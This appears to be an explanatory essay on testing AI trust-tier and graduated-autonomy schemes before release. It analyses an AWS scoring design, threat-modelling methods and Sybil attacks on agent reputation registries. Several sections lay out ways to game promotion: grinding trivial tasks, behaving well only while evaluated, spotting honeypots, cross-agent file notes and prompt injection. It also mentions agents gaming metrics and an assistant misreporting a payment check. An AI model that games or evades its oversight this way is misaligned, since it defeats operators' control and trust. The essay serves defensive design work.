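# Adversarial testing of AI oversight features before deployment

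## Trust tiers, earned autonomy and the case for testing them before release

AI agents are programs built around a language model that can take actions such as opening files, sending messages and issuing refunds. Whoever runs an agent must decide which actions it may take unsupervised, and several recent designs let the agent earn these permissions. For example, an agent that manages a company's file store might only be allowed to list and read files in its first week. Software scores each action, and after a long enough run of good scores, the agent may also write files, and eventually delete them, without anyone checking first.

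Reading the wrong file is usually a small mistake, but a deletion may be permanent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy as factors in its risk. Moving from reading files to deleting them unsupervised increases the risk on all three. It also gives anyone who wants those files deleted a reason to learn how the company computes the score and try to cheat it.

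A scheme like this is an *oversight feature*, meaning a rule or system that decides what an AI agent or its user may do and who checks it. A *tier* is a level of standing with a fixed set of permissions, and the *promotion rule* is the condition an agent or user must meet to enter a higher tier. *Graduated autonomy* is the practice of giving an agent more freedom to act unsupervised as its record improves. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. *Adversarial testing* means looking for ways to exploit a system, as someone who wanted to exploit it would. For a tier scheme, this means testing how the scheme identifies, scores and promotes an agent, what each promotion permits, and how people approve actions or take standing away.

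In May 2026, six national cyber agencies recommended graduated autonomy and trust scores that fall when an agent behaves anomalously (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). They also advised using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is somewhat at odds with giving the most trusted agents full access. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), from Microsoft, describes an open-source system that scores agents from 0 to 1,000 and sorts them into four rings. By default, an agent at 900 or above gets full system access and can modify policies. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a proposal for agents that release software, requires 85% accuracy over 30 decisions for the first increase in autonomy, 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions for the next, and 95% success with no policy violations over 100 deployments for the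 last.

Some features rank people instead. A simple example is GitHub's rule that a maintainer must approve automated runs for first-time contributors. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) introduced a more elaborate system. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI was adding tiers to the programme, and that users approved for the highest tier would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

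### The AWS design

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, published an unusually concrete design in August 2026, with numbers that readers can copy. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a scoring engine gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. Those 50 form a *rolling window*: each new action enters and the oldest drops out. The score is a weighted average of five measures:

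score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Accuracy measures whether the agent completed its tasks with the expected result. Safety covers whether the agent respects boundaries and uses only permitted tools, and whether adversarial content is detected. Consistency falls when the agent's pattern of tool use drifts. Compliance reflects how well the agent reasons before acting and whether it keeps to its guardrails. Efficiency falls when the agent retries needlessly or wastes resources.

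Because the total score is an average, an agent that gets zero on safety and full marks on everything else still scores 80, well within the second-highest tier. AWS therefore also sets a separate minimum score for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down regardless of its total. The effect of this rule depends heavily on that minimum, but AWS does not give its value.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions |
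|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0 to 40 | none (every new agent starts here) | Read and list only; two tools visible |
| T2: Supervised | 41 to 70 | 46 | Adds write operations; a human approves high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71 to 90 | 76 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91 to 100 | 96 | Full access; audit only after the fact |

An agent enters a tier at 5 points above the bottom of the tier's range and loses the tier at the bottom, so an agent near a boundary does not flip back and forth. Promotion is slow because the score must stay above the entry threshold for the entire rolling window. AWS does not say whether the count restarts after each promotion, which would greatly affect how fast an agent could climb from T1 to T4. Demotion is immediate. A breach of the safety floor or the detection of a *prompt injection* triggers it. A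 prompt injection is text that someone plants where an AI agent will read it, hoping the agent will obey it as an instruction.

Human operators affect the score by capping an agent's safety measure. If they reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety measure cannot exceed 70. By the formula above, the agent's total score then cannot exceed 94, which is too low to enter T4.

Two sets of controls stand between the agent and its tools. The first is a set of fast checks inside the agent's own process for problems such as known injection phrases, passwords in a tool's input, or a tool that matches a destructive pattern. AWS treats these as a rough filter. The second, stronger control is a gateway outside the process that checks every tool call against written access rules and denies any call that no rule permits. During probation, one rule forbids all writing, executing and deleting,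 and promotion removes that rule. The tier table does not mention deletion, so when the file agent may start deleting depends on the permits the operator writes for T2 and T3.

When one agent hands work to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies to the whole task, so a T2 agent cannot get a T4 job done by passing it to a T4 agent. An emergency stop denies every tool call, typically within seconds.

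AWS's system also tests agents by inserting artificial cases with known correct behaviour (honeypots) into a small share of live traffic and comparing each agent's sequence of tool calls with the expected one. According to the text, the results stay out of production metrics, but the accompanying diagram shows them flowing back into the scoring engine, so it is unclear whether a failed honeypot lowers an agent's score. Whenever an agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions change, a delivery gate runs the new version through a set of trial tasks, some of them adversarial, before release. A single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial case blocks the release. If safety later falls below the floor in production, the system demotes the agent and restores the last version that passed.

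Other designs differ from AWS's at points where it is vulnerable. AWS gives each agent one score, so good work on easy tasks can count towards permission for dangerous ones. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) attaches trust to individual skills, so a sales agent may qualify leads with full autonomy but only draft contract negotiations. That design also bars AI agents from writing to the trust records, but does not specify how results should move a skill from one level to the next. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) promotes a skill when human reviewers are correcting its output less often than three windows earlier, the correction rate is below a set limit, and the quality scorer, where one exists, supports promotion. A person must also authorise the promotion on the record, whereas AWS describes no human sign-off for promotion.

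### Testing the feature and testing the model

The delivery gate tests only whether this version of the agent misbehaves on these tasks. It doesn't test the promotion rule, so a well-behaved agent would pass even if that rule were badly designed. AWS also doesn't describe any test of whether someone could reach T4 without deserving it.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that adversarial testing of AI has narrowed to finding flaws in models, and they distinguish this from testing the whole system, including the people and rules around the model. They say testers at the design stage should ask how people might game the system and whether the proposed oversight is sufficient and practical. Waiting for a finished product would be too late for much of this work. The argument fits trust tiers well, since how much freedom to allow an agent is itself a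 design choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) likewise treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of.

A simulation from November 2026 shows how much can be tested without a model. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that moves an agent among six levels according to a readiness score. The agent rises one level only after its score exceeds the top of its current range by 0.05 three times in a row, and it falls only if its score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. They ran the rule on 100 simulated histories in which the agent's condition deteriorates for 20 steps and then recovers.

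When the decline came all at once, the rule cut the agent's authority immediately. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the rule reacted only in the 4 histories that still contained one large drop. In these gradual declines, the agent held more authority than its score supported for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 bad steps. A rule that demoted as cautiously as it promoted reduced this to about 10 steps.

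The exact figures come from synthetic data and uncalibrated settings and probably mean little elsewhere, but the flaw doesn't depend on them. Shihab and colleagues point out that it follows from the written rule. If only a sharp drop can lower the level, a slow decline never will, however far it goes. The AWS design avoids this particular problem because an agent loses its tier once its score falls below the range, however slowly.

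Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists several even more mundane flaws of this kind, which an outside team, Periculo, identified in the toolkit's configuration. A *threat model* is a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, and how. One of the flaws is that the toolkit allows every action by default if nobody has loaded any policies. Questioning a language model would not have revealed this default, because it is part of the toolkit's configuration.

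### Who might attack a tier scheme

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* classifies attackers by whether they have legitimate access, whether they want a benefit or want to do damage, and whether they work alone or in a group. The survey was written with file-sharing networks and marketplaces like eBay in mind, but the same distinctions apply to agents and their users. At least six parties seem worth considering.

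An outsider has no account and no permissions, and can only put text where the agent will find it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The outsider doesn't need to earn a higher tier, because the attack uses permissions that someone else's agent has already earned. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* attributes most of the risk of agents to the tools they can reach, and on that view each promotion makes an agent a more valuable target.

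A paying user has legitimate access but may want the agent to do more than the user's standing allows. If the feature sorts users into tiers, as OpenAI's does, such a user would aim for a higher tier.

The operator is easier to overlook as an adversary because the scheme appears to exist for the operator's benefit. But an operator may be tired of approving actions, or may be selling a product to customers who want full autonomy. Operators also choose much of the work an agent does, and in the AWS pattern they can change the thresholds. If one company runs the agent and another relies on its tier, the first has a clear conflict of interest. Hoffman and colleagues call falsifying one's own standing "self-promotion".

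Rivals, by contrast, want to lower an agent's reputation. The survey calls doing this through false reports slander. Automatic penalties may let rivals do it without filing any report. If a system demotes an agent as soon as it detects injected text, a rival who can insert such text into the agent's work might cause a demotion without ever controlling the agent.

Attackers can also be insiders, which here means staff, although Hoffman and colleagues use the word for anyone with legitimate access. An insider may be the person who approves high-risk actions or edits the trust records, but need not be so senior. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

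The last party is the agent itself, which can game a trust system without malice or a plan. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can find shortcuts that satisfy the letter of an objective, and that some change their behaviour during evaluations. AWS's delivery gate and honeypots both lose much of their value if the agent can tell a test from real work. Weber and Taneja and *The Agentic Company OS* both prevent the crudest form of gaming, in which an agent edits its own standing, but neither measure stops an agent from behaving well only while its behaviour counts towards that standing.

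These parties can also work together. A user and an operator might both want a high score, and Hoffman and colleagues consider coordinated attackers harder to detect than single ones.

### Why test before release, and what that misses

Trust tiers are a bad fit for an approach where a company launches the scheme, watches for abuse and fixes what turns up, mainly because people build things that depend on the tiers. Much software does improve this way, and AWS has made its weights and thresholds easy to change.

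Once an agent reaches T3, its operator will probably stop assigning staff to approvals the agent no longer needs, and other teams will design their work around an agent that can modify files on its own. Tightening the rule later breaks processes that honest users depend on. The company will face pressure to leave a known weakness alone or to exempt everyone already promoted, including those who cheated.

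The records are harder to fix than the scoring formula. Suppose the company learns after six months that agents could earn high scores by repeating trivial tasks. It can change the formula that afternoon, but its existing records still reflect what the old formula rewarded. It may be able to recompute some scores from the logs. If the logs lack the right information, it has to either send every agent back to T1 or trust standings it knows are unreliable.

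Attackers can start on the day of release. Impersonators exploited Twitter's paid verification within days of its launch in November 2022. A tier scheme that rewards a long record gives attackers even more reason to start early, since a record that looks ordinary for months may be more useful to them than a new one. They also may not have to guess the rule. AWS published its weights and tier boundaries as a starting template, so a weakness in those numbers could affect many companies at once.

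One objection to testing before release is that some weaknesses appear only in use. Majumdar and colleagues concede that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise considers the risks of agents difficult to assess fully in advance, and recommends phased deployment with continuous evaluation.

This argument is strongest for the parts of the scheme that involve people. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate can mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. A short trial with attentive, newly trained reviewers is unlikely to show which one a company will have after a year of routine approvals. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional known errors to find out whether reviewers are still checking carefully. It is also hard to predict what a high-tier account will be worth to a criminal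 before any such accounts exist.

The reply is much weaker for the promotion and demotion rules. These rules are arithmetic, so a company can work out before release how they will respond in production to a slow decline or a run of trivial tasks. If it waits for live use to expose a flaw, agents may already have deleted files under permissions they should never have had.

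## Finding possible attacks in the written design

A team can start looking for attacks as soon as someone has written down how the feature will work. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what is the team building, what could go wrong with it, what should the team do about that, and was the work good enough? For a tier scheme, a good answer to the first question is a diagram of the tiers and every way of moving between them.

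### Drawing the tiers and the moves between them

Each tier is a state, and each way an agent's standing can change is a transition. The AWS design has four states, with promotions and demotions between them. Other transitions are easier to miss, such as an agent starting over as a new agent or an employee editing a threshold. For each transition, the team asks who can trigger it, what evidence it requires, and who benefits.

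| Transition | Who can trigger it | Evidence | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | The agent and whoever chooses its tasks | Scores over the rolling window | The operator, users, anyone who can influence the agent |
| Demotion for a low score | The agent, whoever chooses its tasks, people who reject its proposals | The same scores and the rejection rate | Rivals |
| Demotion for a detected injection | Anyone whose text ends up in the agent's tool calls | A match with a known phrase | Rivals |
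| Reset to T1 | Whoever can register a new agent | None described | An operator with a bad record to escape |
| Delegation | An agent that hands over a task | The lowest tier in the chain | A low-tier agent, if nobody records the handover |
| Manual change | Staff who can edit thresholds, access rules or the trust database | None | Anyone who wants to skip the scoring |

Some of the evidence for promoting an agent comes from parties with an interest in the promotion. Part of the compliance measure depends on whether the agent gave reasons before acting, and the agent writes those reasons itself. AWS also doubles the penalty when an agent fails after expressing too much confidence, but an agent could avoid the doubling by always claiming to be unsure. The accuracy measure relies on expected results that someone has to write, and if that person works for the operator, the operator is partly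 grading its own agent.

Manual tier changes require no evidence. AWS stores each agent's current tier in a database, and the enforcement software looks it up at every tool call. Anyone who can write to that database can therefore give an agent the same tier that a perfect record would earn it. AWS does not say who has this permission.

It's unclear what counts as a new agent for the reset, because AWS doesn't say whether an agent with a new prompt has to start again at T1. AWS also gives a model update as one reason an agent might be accurate on Monday and unreliable on Tuesday. Yet the delivery gate might not run when an outside supplier updates the model, because the agent's own prompt and settings stay the same. The same uncertainty about identity matters for Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many parties.

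The diagram also helps the team estimate how quickly an agent could move up the tiers. On the quickest reading of the AWS rule, an agent with perfect scores could qualify for every tier after about 50 actions. On the slowest reading, it needs 50 actions to get its first full score, must keep that score for 49 more, and starts over in each tier, for a total of 3 × 99 = 297 actions. AWS mentions no minimum time, so a busy agent might complete either number of actions in an afternoon.

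### STRIDE, abuse cases and attack trees

STRIDE is a Microsoft method that gives analysts six kinds of threat to look for. As Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, analysts draw how data moves between people, programs and data stores, then look up which kinds of threat apply to each part. A user, for example, is open to spoofing and repudiation, while a running program is open to all six. Analysts then use checklists to identify concrete threats of each kind and write them down.

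*Spoofing* means impersonating a legitimate user or program. If an agent could pass as a T4 agent at the AWS gateway, it would get full access without any record of its own. *Tampering* means illegitimately modifying data or programs, and the trust database is the clearest target. *Repudiation* means being able to deny an action. AWS describes detailed audit records of agents' actions but not of staff changes to the thresholds, so an operator might lower a threshold, let an agent through and later deny it.

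*Information disclosure* means someone obtains information they shouldn't have. AWS lets operators ask in plain English why the system made a decision. An attacker with the same access could learn what raises a score, and perhaps which cases are honeypots. *Denial of service* means making something unavailable to the people who need it. AWS's injection check looks for known phrases, so an agent might lose its tier for copying a security newsletter passage that quotes one of those phrases into a file. *Elevation of privilege* means gaining access to protected resources, as a T2 agent would if it got a T4 agent to act on its behalf.

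STRIDE doesn't fit well when an agent is promoted without breaking any rules. If an agent reaches T4 through a long run of trivial tasks, nobody has impersonated anyone or altered a record. An analyst could call this elevation of privilege, but probably wouldn't find it by using a checklist written for ordinary software.

Abuse cases are better suited to this kind of problem. An *abuse case*, or misuse case, describes how someone could use a normal function of the system to cause harm. According to Scandariato and colleagues, analysts brainstorm possible misuses of each function in turn, without a checklist. The usual template also has a place to list "capture points", where the system could prevent or detect the misuse.

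Under the AWS rule, the lowest tier in the chain applies to delegated work. Suppose a T2 agent and a T4 agent share a project folder, and the T4 agent reads the notes there before starting work. Someone who controls the T2 agent could have it leave a note with a request to delete an old archive. If the T4 agent complies, it uses its own permissions, and the lowest-tier rule may not apply because nobody formally delegated anything.

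One defense would be to label each note with its author's tier. Another is what NVIDIA calls taint tracing. The system marks any run that has taken in untrusted data, then blocks sensitive tools or asks for fresh approval. NVIDIA warns that this is almost intractable in general for fully autonomous agents, since untrusted data can spread to any later step. Requiring approval for every deletion would be cruder but easier to get right.

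An *attack tree* starts from the attacker's goal and splits it into ways of achieving it. Some branches are alternatives, while others list conditions that must all hold. Here is a tree for the goal of reaching T4 without deserving it:

- An agent holds T4 without deserving it (any one of A to E is enough)
  - A. The agent earns its score on work that proves little (all three conditions)
    - Someone who wants the promotion can choose the agent's tasks
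    - Easy tasks count as much as difficult ones
    - The score stays high enough for long enough
  - B. The agent gets good marks for bad work (one or more)
    - The author of the expected results wants the promotion
    - Plausible written reasons earn marks that the actions don't merit
    - Reviewers approve bad proposals out of habit
  - C. The agent behaves well only until promotion (both conditions)
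    - The agent, or whoever controls it, knows when its behaviour counts
    - No check at T4 catches the change in time
  - D. The agent takes over standing that a different agent earned (either)
    - A new model, prompt or owner inherits the old agent's tier
    - The agent impersonates one that is already at T4
  - E. Someone bypasses the score (any one)
    - An employee lowers the thresholds or changes the weights
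    - An employee or intruder writes T4 into the trust database
    - An employee removes the access rules that enforce the lower tiers

The tree also helps a team decide what to fix. Each condition can carry an estimate of its *attack cost*, meaning the least money, time or number of accounts an attacker needs to reach a stated goal. Where the attacker has alternatives, the team uses the lowest of their costs. Where several conditions must all hold, the team adds their costs, provided the same money, time or accounts can't be used to meet more than one. Suppose branch A takes a week of trivial tasks, but forty employees already have the database password needed for branch E. Making easy tasks count for less would then do little to protect T4 from those employees. The team can still close branch A by removing any one of its three conditions.

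Some branches need only arithmetic, such as the AWS cap on the safety measure. If the cap is always 100 minus the percentage of proposals that people reject, then 20% rejections allow a safety measure of 80. With full marks on everything else, the agent scores 96, the entry score for T4. An agent could therefore gain full access while people reject nearly one in five of its proposals, unless the safety floor is above 80. The real rejection rate may also be lower than the agent deserves, because AWS describes only a review of flagged anomalies at T3, so people may review few of the agent's proposals before its promotion to T4.

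### What becomes possible only after the change

A team also needs to know which attacks the feature introduces, which depends on what access its agents had before. AWS says most teams give their agents either full access or read-only access. If agents previously had full access, tiers mainly remove permissions, and the new risks are attacks on the tier scheme itself, such as getting a rival's agent demoted. A team whose agents could previously only read faces those risks too, and each promotion also lets a compromised agent do more.

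The simplest way to compare the old and new systems is to list what each party can do in each, and cross out whatever appears on both lists. The team should then check what each remaining new permission allows when combined with the old ones. For example, an agent that can read the payroll folder may be harmless if it can't send the contents anywhere. If the new system also lets it write to a folder shared with suppliers, it could show every supplier what the staff earn. Someone who reviewed only the new permission might miss this, because it may look harmless by itself.

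NVIDIA points out that an attack needs a way to get the attacker's data into the system and an effect that the data can trigger. Analysts can list every path from one to the other in a fixed workflow, but a fully autonomous agent chooses its own next step, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the task. It is easier to list only the start and end points. If an agent reads text from six outside sources and a promotion gives it four new tools, the team has 24 pairs to discuss. Larger systems may need formal analysis of permissions.

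### How many threats people find

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well people do with STRIDE. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a newspaper-publishing system from about 50 pages of documentation. Two security experts then judged the results using two measures:

precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats that apply

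Most of the threats the teams reported were correct (average precision was 0.81), but the teams missed nearly two thirds of the threats they should have found (average recall was 0.36). The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Results varied widely, from one team that missed 2 of 55 threats to another that missed 52 of 60.

In a third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31. The students in the first two years hadn't found the method difficult, and Scandariato and colleagues got the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. The hours a team spent had no clear relationship to the number of correct threats it found.

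The study had students use one method, with no comparison group, so it can't show whether STRIDE is better than the alternatives. The experts counted omissions against a fixed catalogue of threats and marked a reported threat correct only if it matched an entry, so they might have counted an original attack on a promotion rule as a mistake. Professionals who know their own product may achieve a recall above 0.36, but the study gives little evidence of how often anyone would spot a threat that isn't in a catalogue. The result is a good reason not to rely on a single team's list.

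STRIDE seemed to improve the students' thinking. In the third year, the teams left deletion out of the access requirements they wrote before using STRIDE, although it was relevant to the system. The requirements they wrote afterwards were more accurate and often included a second layer of protection in case the first failed. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because there were only four teams.

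Evidence comparing abuse cases with attack trees is also limited. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. However, Opdahl and Sindre didn't assess whether the threats were correct, so the longer lists may not have been better.

### Whether language models help

Language models can produce threat lists quickly, but the evidence on the quality of those lists is mixed. The most encouraging result comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026). Adamov, Fucci and colleagues compared their own GPT-5 tool with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool on two applications whose makers had deliberately built in a total of 70 flaws. Both tools received only diagrams and descriptions. The GPT-5 tool covered 65 of the flaws, while Microsoft's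 covered 39. For an AI customer-support feature with ten known flaws, the GPT-5 tool covered all ten and Microsoft's covered none.

This experiment measured something like recall but not precision, so a tool that produced many irrelevant threats could still score well. The 65 also includes merged results from two differently prompted runs on the larger application, which had 63 flaws. One run covered 54, the other covered 52, and together they covered 58. Merging several lists looks like an easy way to find more flaws, though someone then has to read a longer list.

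Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems involving biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly overall and were particularly bad at finding the threats that experts had found. Differences in what the tools were measured against may explain part of the gap between these results and the more positive ones above. Deliberately vulnerable applications tend to contain well-known flaws, whereas experts may also think of problems specific to the system. An unusual promotion rule seems closer to a system-specific problem.

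Models also have trouble with threats that lead to other threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gives the example of eavesdropping on a connection in a 5G network. Nearly all the models' answers recognised this as information disclosure but missed the spoofing and tampering that could follow. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting 5G threats into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement was not consistent and not enough for reliable threat modelling. *GARAGE* (2026), an evaluation of generated attack paths for vehicles, found that the models it tested were much better at general attack patterns than at threats that depend on implementation details.

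These weaknesses matter for tier schemes, where an attack may involve earning a promotion, waiting, and then combining a new permission with an old one. Models stronger than GPT-5 have since appeared and may do better. For now, it seems sensible to have a model draft several lists and have people who know the scheme work through the multi-step attacks.

### Published lists of agent risks

Teams can start from an existing framework. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, covers agents that work across organisations. It distinguishes three settings: singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent; federated governance, where several organisations share an environment and agree on rules; and open environments, where agents interact on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.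 For each risk, the framework identifies who is in a position to act.

That last point is useful for earned trust because the AWS emergency stop and lowest-tier rule both depend on controlling the gateway. If a supplier's agent joins a task, the buyer may not be able to stop it, and someone has to decide whether the supplier's T3 means the same as the buyer's. But Reid and colleagues focus on failures that arise between agents and exclude cases where the people in charge break agreed rules, so they would not cover a supplier that inflates its own agent's record to impress a buyer.

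OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for AI agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of its entries to real incidents or exploits. The ten risks are:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
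6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Several of these could undermine a tier without changing anyone's score. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a coding assistant whose powerful access token leaks to an agent with fewer privileges. An attacker can then use the weaker agent to delete a private code repository. In an example of memory poisoning, planted text changes an agent's behaviour weeks later, by which time the agent might have been promoted.

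In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an assistant wrongly assures a finance employee that a fraudulent supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and the employee approves it. Under the AWS design, this approval would help keep the agent's rejection rate low, so the fraud could count in favour of promotion.

The OWASP list mostly concerns the misuse of permissions an agent already has, and none of its ten headings is about how the agent earned them. The closest heading is probably rogue agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of that entry, includes agents that game the metrics people assign them. That would cover an agent gaming its own score, but a team still has to consider users, operators and rivals who manipulate the score to help or harm the agent.

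### A ranked list of claims to test

The threat model should end in claims that a test could prove false, such as "no agent reaches T3 without a human having reviewed a write action". A claim like "the promotion rule is robust" is too vague to check. Thinking about priorities early also helps. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The group that considered risk last finished earlier and found more medium- and low-priority threats.

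For the AWS design, a reasonable list would put the claims whose failure could do the most damage at the top:

1. Only the promotion rule can raise an agent's tier. Testers can try every staff role on a copy of the system.
2. A low-tier agent can't get a T4 agent to delete anything, even through a shared file. Testers can use dummy files and harmless requests.
3. An agent with a new model or prompt doesn't keep its old tier until the new version has earned it. The design leaves this open, so the designers must first decide what should happen.
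4. No agent reaches T3 without a human having reviewed a write action. This is false as the design stands. T2 allows writing but doesn't require it, and people approve only high-risk actions, so an agent could earn its promotion entirely by reading.
5. No agent reaches T3 while failing most of its tasks. This is also false on paper. An agent with an accuracy of 5 out of 100 and full marks on everything else scores 76.25, just above the entry score. Its other marks would probably suffer too, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.
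6. Nobody outside the company can lower an agent's tier by sending it text. This is probably false, since a detected injection triggers a demotion. Testers can check whether an agent that merely quotes a known phrase loses its tier.

The designers can start on the reviewed writes and the failed tasks immediately, since the published rules already refute the claims about them. Before anyone sees test results for the other claims, the team should write down who will run each test and what would count as a failure. One deleted dummy file would count as a failure for the claim about shared files.

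## Fake, discarded and sold identities

An agent's record is useful only if it stays attached to the party that earned it. Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 300 refunds correctly and reaches T3. If the shop also ran nineteen other agents that failed, bought this one from another firm, or has just changed the model behind it, the 300 refunds are much weaker evidence of the agent's reliability than they seem.

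### Many identities for one party

Sybil attacks, usually associated with coordinated reviews or votes such as ratings on X's Community Notes, can also work in a scheme like AWS's, where each agent's score comes from its own actions. Suppose an unreliable agent has a 10% chance of earning a promotion by luck. An operator who registers 20 copies has an 88% chance that at least one is promoted (1 − 0.9^20, if their results are independent), and can then retire the rest. The company can notice this only if it knows that all 20 belong to the same operator.

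A company that registers every agent itself can at least try to check. In an open network with no trusted registrar, Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that such checks are practically impossible. A participant there can test newcomers directly, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them. A direct test has to be something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving many hard computing puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

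- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at once, an attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same computer for each test.
- If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a new one, attackers who hold q identities can create as many more as they like.
- If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can obtain about N/q identities, where N is the number of honest participants. The attacker satisfies a different group of q vouchers each time.

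An open network would therefore need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of all of them, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur considers this unrealistic at scale. Most tier schemes have a central registrar, so the attack isn't inevitable for them, but the registrar still has to ensure that no operator registers twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for this. Requiring an email address wouldn't be enough, since one person can have dozens.

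Another approach is to allow fake identities but make them useless. Whether this can work depends on the *reputation function*, which takes the pattern of who trusts or rates whom and gives each participant a score. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged. For example, an average star rating is symmetric because it doesn't depend on who the raters are. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, although some asymmetric ones are.

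An attacker can exploit a symmetric reputation function, which scores participants only by their position in the network of ratings, by copying the whole network. Suppose Ann has the best reputation among 1,000 participants and the attacker has a mediocre one. The attacker creates 1,000 fake participants who rate each other in the same pattern as the real ones. The copy of Ann is in the same position as the real Ann, so the function must give both the same score, and the attacker ties for first place without doing any honest work.

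Asymmetric reputation functions can resist an attacker who copies the network with fake accounts by measuring everyone's reputation from a trusted starting point that the attacker can't copy. One way is to treat trust between two participants as a pipe of limited capacity, and score each participant by the maximum flow that can reach them from the starting point. No pipe leads from it to the copied network, so every fake account scores zero. If the attacker connects the fakes to a real account, they can receive only what already flows into that account.

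This protects the score but not everything that depends on it. An attacker might still rise in the rankings by withdrawing trust that a rival needs. If each of ten fakes scores as well as the attacker's real account, together they may be able to take ten times as much. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for each other.

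### An open registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 ratings on three blockchains from the launches in January and February 2026 until 13 May. They also retrieved the linked files, transaction fees and payments to agents.

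To find reviewers who might be the same party, the researchers identified the account that first sent each reviewer money. They traced these payments back to their source and flagged reviewers who shared a source. Then they removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and recalculated every agent's score.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
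| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money doesn't prove that two reviewers are the same party, since strangers might have withdrawn their first funds from the same exchange. But reviewers in the largest groups also seemed automated, moving through long lists of agents and reusing the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

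For agents with some unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

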